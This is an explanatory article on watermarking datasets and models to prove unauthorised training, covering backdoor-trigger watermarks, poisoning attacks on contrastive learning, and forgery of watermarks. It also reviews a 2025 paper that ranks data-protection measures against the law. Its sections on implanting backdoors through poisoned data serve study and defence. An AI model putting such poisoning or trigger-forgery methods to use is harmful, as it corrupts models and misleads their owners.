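Checking a model also reveals the watermark. The owner has to send marked pictures to the suspect model, and the company that runs it can keep them, work out the trigger and block it before the next check. *ZeroMark*, a 2024 NeurIPS paper by Guo, Li and others, notes that earlier methods assume a single, private verification. It proposes a check that doesn't require sending marked pictures. The owner queries the model with pictures close to the boundary between two classes, where a small change would alter the answer, and looks for traces of the watermark in how the model behaves there.

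The company can also tamper with the model itself. Qi and colleagues studied this problem in model ownership verification, which tests whether a suspect model is a copy or a modified version of a protected one. They changed the weights of image generators that carried watermarks from earlier work. For one of these watermarks, SleeperMark, random changes had to reach a size of 0.009 before detection became noticeably worse, while changes chosen to do the most damage had that effect at 0.0003, one thirtieth of the size.

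Their own method, Cert-LAS, has a mathematical guarantee against such changes if they are small enough. During training, the owner adds random noise to the generator's weights, with more noise in the layers that later fine-tuning is likely to disturb. Despite the noise, the generator learns to make images that look normal to people but that a private classifier assigns to the wrong class. To check a suspect generator, the verifier adds noise again and measures how often the private classifier makes the intended mistake. The verifier then uses a paired t-test to compare the result with that of an independently trained generator. Qi and colleagues prove that the gap between the two results has a guaranteed minimum as long as the total change to the weights stays within a bound.

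The guarantee does not cover larger changes or extend to datasets. The owner of a model can build in this robustness during training, which the owner of a dataset does not control. For that reason, Qi and colleagues consider dataset watermarks insufficient for protecting models against a well-informed thief. Cert-LAS also requires more than black-box access, because a trusted authority has to obtain a copy of the suspect model, for example its weights.

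### Data without labels

Li told *IEEE Spectrum* that the technique applies to many kinds of machine learning, although the study focused on classification. The experiments with texts and graphs partly support his claim, but those were classification tasks too. Many image models now learn first from unlabelled pictures, often by contrastive learning, as SimCLR does.

A watermark that links a trigger to a label can't be used on unlabeled data. *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) evaluates six existing attacks on contrastive learning as possible replacements. None was a straightforward substitute. Two depend heavily on knowing what the model will later be used for, which a dataset's owner usually can't know. The CTRL attack was sensitive to the choice of dataset and model, and several attacks had low success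 rates.

Dai and colleagues nevertheless found that four of the six could serve as watermarks with a different test. Pictures with the trigger end up unusually close together in the model's feature space, whatever they show, even when the attack fails to push them into a chosen class. The owner can measure this clustering directly, or look for its effects in the outputs of a classifier built on top of the model. Li's broader idea of marking the data and testing the model statistically therefore extends to unlabelled data, although his original watermark and test do not.

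### Statistical evidence and legal proof

A p-value of $10^{-100}$ means that the difference between marked and unmarked pictures is almost certainly not due to which pictures the owner picked. It is not the probability that the model is innocent. To estimate how often the test would flag innocent models, one would have to try it on many of them, trained on different data by different people. The 48 innocent results in the main paper come from a small set of models trained on clean versions of the same six datasets.

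*Data Taggants* (Bouaziz, Usunier and El Mhamdi, 2025), from Meta's research lab, makes the related criticism that earlier approaches had no guarantee against false positives, and it proposes a method that doesn't use backdoors.

Another attack is forgery. In *Unveiling the Achilles' Heel*, Zhiying Li, Zhi Liu and colleagues (2024) imagine an owner who sues a company and has to present the watermark in court. The company then produces a different pattern that passes the same test. In their experiments, an existing detection method found 90% to 100% of the marked pictures in CIFAR-10, depending on the watermark. The forged patterns then gave about as strong a result as the originals. With one BadNets watermark, both had a p-value of about $10^{-173}$. The researchers conclude that the court would have to reject the owner's claim.

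That conclusion is too strong, because in the same experiments neither the original nor the forged patterns affected models that weren't trained on the protected dataset. If a company forges a pattern that works on its model, it therefore helps to show that the model contains the backdoor. But passing the test doesn't identify the dataset's owner, since someone else could forge a working pattern and claim the dataset. An owner could guard against this by depositing the trigger with a third party before publishing the data, to establish who had it first.

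Even a perfect test would leave much for a court to decide. The company may have built on a model that somebody else trained, or collected the marked pictures from another website without knowing their source. The court would also have to decide whether the licence covered the use and whether training on the data infringed any right in it. Xu's article describes a more modest use of the method, in which the owner flags a suspicious model and then investigates further. To settle the matter, the owner would probably need the company's training records, which the company is unlikely to hand over unless the law requires it.

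## The 2025 proposal on data protection and regulation

*Rethinking Data Protection in the (Generative) Artificial Intelligence Era* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2025) discusses which data in AI systems need protection, how strongly, and what the law should require. It is a 13-page perspective for a broad scientific audience and gives the joint position of Li and ten co-authors. They posted it in July 2025 and last revised it that September.

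Li and colleagues define data broadly because they think protecting stored files is no longer enough. They count a trained model as data, since it holds a compact version of the information in its training data. They also include system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) and the knowledge bases a model draws on before answering, because both shape how the model behaves in use. User input counts because it can contain private details or trade secrets. They cite Samsung, which banned employees from using ChatGPT in 2023 after a leak of sensitive code. Generated content counts because developers can train new models on it, which might pass on copyrighted material in a form that no longer looks copied.

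*Privacy and Copyright Protection in Generative AI* (2023) had already argued for protecting data through its whole life cycle instead of one step at a time. The 2025 paper mainly adds a ranking of the ways to do this.

### The four levels

The ranking runs from the measures that restrict the use of data most to those that restrict it least.

| Level | What it means | Example | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
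| 1. Non-usability | Nobody can train or run a model on the data without permission | Encryption | The data is useless to anyone without the key |
| 2. Privacy-preservation | Developers can use the data, but the sensitive parts stay hidden | Differential privacy, which adds random noise to mask each person's contribution | The noise tends to make the model less accurate |
| 3. Traceability | Developers can use nearly all the data, and others can establish where data or a model came from and how it has been used | Watermarks | The data changes slightly, and nothing prevents misuse |
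| 4. Deletability | Developers can use the data freely, but must be able to remove it and its influence from the model later | Retraining from scratch without the data | The developer pays for training again |

Suppose an illustrator posts pictures online, and a company wants to train an image generator on them. At level 1, encryption would defeat the purpose of posting the pictures. The illustrator could instead use a cloaking tool such as Glaze, which the paper cites, to change the pictures subtly so that models have trouble imitating the style. This protection may not last, since researchers have already proposed attacks that defeat protections for training data, according to the survey *U Can't Gen This?* (2024).

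Level 2 could hide a face or a home address in the pictures, but it wouldn't protect the style, which isn't private. At level 3, the illustrator could watermark the pictures and later test whether the generator had learned from them. According to the paper, traceability requires slight changes to the data, but a backdoor watermark also leaves a backdoor in models trained by people who had permission to use the data. At level 4, the illustrator could ask the company to take the pictures out of the model, but would first have to know that they were in it, so in practice level 4 often depends on level 3.

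Li and colleagues describe the levels as a clear gradient from strong protection and low utility to weak protection and high utility. The illustrator's case doesn't fit this gradient well, because level 2 ranks above level 3 but helps the illustrator less. Deletion is also a different kind of measure from the other levels. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) leaves it out of a classification of privacy settings because deletion acts on past uses of data, while the classification covers future ones. Of the 200 settings in its audit that fell outside the classification, 73 were deletion controls. *U Can't Gen This?* likewise finds that the methods for protecting training data have diverging goals. The four levels rank measures by how much they restrict the first use of the data, not by how well they protect the owner, who may need several levels at once.

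### Data protection and data safety

Li and colleagues distinguish data protection from data safety. Data protection means control over data as an asset, which covers who owns it, who may use it, where it came from and whether its owner can have it removed. Data safety concerns harm from the content of data or from a model's behaviour, such as deepfakes, discrimination or dangerous instructions. A company that trains an image generator on the illustrator's pictures without permission violates data protection even if the generator never harms anyone. Using the generator to make a deepfake is a safety problem, whether or not the company licensed the pictures.

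Data safety and data protection can affect each other. Poisoning training data is a safety problem, but it can also make a model reveal private examples. Model theft is a failure of protection, and the thief can use the model to mass-produce deepfakes. Li and colleagues call data safety equally critical, but they concentrate on protection because they think control over data is "often a prerequisite" for dealing with complex safety issues.

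Some safety problems require knowledge of the training data. To trace a backdoor to the examples that caused it, an investigator needs to know what was in the data and where it came from. Removing illegal images from a training set requires finding them first.

Much other safety work doesn't depend on control over data. BEAT, the detector Li helped to develop, catches triggers in prompts without knowledge of how the model was trained. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the EU's AI Act, bans AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. Its suggested safeguards include training models to refuse, filtering their output and detecting abuse. Only one item on its list, data cleaning, is clearly about training data.

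Safety can even require weaker data protection. The paper counts fairness as part of data safety, and a developer checking whether a model treats ethnic groups differently may need to know people's ethnicity, which EU law protects as sensitive data. The AI Act already let providers of high-risk systems process such data to correct bias. The 2026 regulation extends this permission to other providers and to organisations that use AI systems, but only where strictly necessary. The EU's data protection authorities had asked for such narrow limits in January, according to the National Law Review. The claim that protection is "often a prerequisite" for safety is therefore too strong, or at least the paper doesn't show it. It gives examples where protection helps safety, but none where the two conflict in this way.

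### Three gaps in the law

The first gap is enforcement across borders. In the paper's example, a developer might collect a dataset in the United States, host it in Singapore, and use it to train a model for customers in Europe, where only part of the law may apply. Li and colleagues reject following the strictest law everywhere, because it would often cost too much and make the data less useful than it needs to be. They would prefer common minimum standards, or legal systems that recognise each other's rules. They also imagine software that adjusts its protections to local law, but don't explain how to build it.

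The second gap is that some laws give people a right to have their data deleted, but developers have no good way to remove data from a trained model. The laws rarely specify how developers should do it.

The third gap is that many data protection laws cover only personal data. For example, China's Personal Information Protection Law covers information about identifiable people but not anonymised data, as DigiChina's *Translation* shows. Copyright and trade-secret law cover other material unevenly, and it is unclear which rules apply to the models themselves. Wei and Pan, two legal scholars at Zhejiang University, also conclude in *A Study of Rights Protection Path of Generative Artificial Intelligence Training Data* that China's current framework can't settle many questions about rights in training data.

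Li and colleagues propose three main remedies. The first is traceability by design, which could require developers to disclose their datasets, keep logs and add watermarks. The second is technical requirements that data be deletable, and the third is laws that cover non-personal data such as artworks and models. For cross-border problems, they suggest international agreements or shared certification standards.

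The paper also classifies 18 laws, guidelines and plans by the levels they cover, and says there is broad agreement on the need for all four levels. Its table doesn't support that for deletability, which it marks for only three of the 18: the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the AI Act and the California Consumer Privacy Act. The mark for the AI Act is generous. According to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act generally leaves the GDPR as it is, so a person who wants their data deleted would mainly rely on the GDPR.

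The table also conflicts with the text on China. According to the text in the version of 19 July 2025, Chinese law nominally protects deletion, but enforcement remains limited. The table marks deletability for none of the seven Chinese documents. Perhaps it counts only rights that work in practice, but that would make its mark for the GDPR odd, since the paper uses the GDPR as its example of a deletion right that is hard to carry out.

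### What has changed since July 2025

The same version of the paper lists the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI as a draft, although the final code had come out nine days earlier. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), the Commission could enforce the underlying rules against new models from August 2026 and against existing ones from August 2027. The code is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list.

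The copyright chapter partly closes the third gap. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), signatories promise not to get around paywalls or collect data from websites that courts or public authorities recognise as persistent, large-scale infringers. They must also respect owners who opt out of text and data mining, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. The illustrator could therefore get something like level 1 just by opting out, at least from companies that signed the code and follow it.

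The EU published a final template for summaries of training data on 24 July 2025, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*. This is a step towards the disclosure that Li and colleagues want, but a summary is unlikely to show whether one person's pictures were in the dataset.

Regulators have done more to make AI output traceable. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has required providers to mark generated content in machine-readable form. Systems already on the market had until 2 December, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced voluntary guidance on how to comply.

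China acted earlier, with labelling rules that took effect on 1 September 2025. The rules, set out in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于印发《人工智能生成合成内容标识办法》的通知* (2025), provide for both labels that users can notice and hidden labels in the file's data. Digital Policy Alert's *China* records that a technical standard on how to apply the labels took effect the same day. The labels can show that a picture came from an AI system, but not whose pictures the system was trained on, which is what the illustrator wants to know.

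Rules on personal data have changed less. In August 2026, Caixin Global's *China's AI Boom Raises the Stakes for Personal Data Protection* (2026) described draft Chinese rules for organisations that handle personal information on a large scale, with measures such as encryption and anonymisation. A separate EU proposal to amend the GDPR was still in the legislative process in July 2026, according to Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

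### Whether developers can delete data from a model

A technical mandate for deletability would have to define deletion, which is hard. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024), Bogen, Cooper and colleagues argue that people use the term "machine unlearning" for two different aims: removal, which means eliminating the influence of particular training data on a model, and suppression, which means keeping a model from producing certain outputs. Christopher Choquette-Choo and Nicolas Papernot co-wrote both this paper and the 2021 paper on unlearning that Li and colleagues cite when they explain why deletion is difficult.

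Nobody can locate a single training example in a model's weights and delete it. The dependable way to remove it is to train a new model on the dataset without that example, which is often prohibitively expensive for large models. Some methods reduce the retraining while giving the same guarantee, but they usually work only if the developer trained the original model in a special way. California's privacy law gives businesses 45 days to answer a deletion request, or 90 with an extension. A developer could group requests, but might still have to retrain the same model many times.

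The developer also has to decide what to remove. If someone asks for their pictures to be deleted, it is unclear whether that includes family photographs or pictures where they are only in the background. Training sets are rarely sorted by person, and the tools for finding someone's pictures make mistakes.

Even perfect removal doesn't guarantee that the model will stop producing similar material. The image generator CommonCanvas was trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. These included no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but some were personal photographs that showed him, and the generator can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse. The illustrator could have the same problem if other people's imitations stayed in the training data.

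Suppression takes fewer resources, but it leaves the data's influence in the model. A filter may also need to keep the information it is supposed to block.

Not all of these objections count against Li and colleagues. They define deletability as removing data and its influence, and retraining does that regardless of what the new model produces. They also acknowledge that retraining is costly and that faster methods only approximate it. Bogen and colleagues accept that removal may be enough if the complaint is about lack of consent, which may be the illustrator's only concern.

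But Li and colleagues mostly attribute the gap to technology lagging behind the law, and better algorithms would close only part of it. It is still disputed whether the GDPR's right to erasure covers trained models. In a 2019 case about search results, the EU's top court required Google to hide links from users in the EU, but not necessarily to delete the underlying information. If lawmakers also let AI developers hide information rather than remove it from their models, compliance would be much easier but wouldn't meet the paper's definition of level 4. Requiring removal would mean that developers of the largest models had to retrain them or find a much cheaper method with the same guarantee. The paper calls for a mandate without saying how developers should meet that cost.
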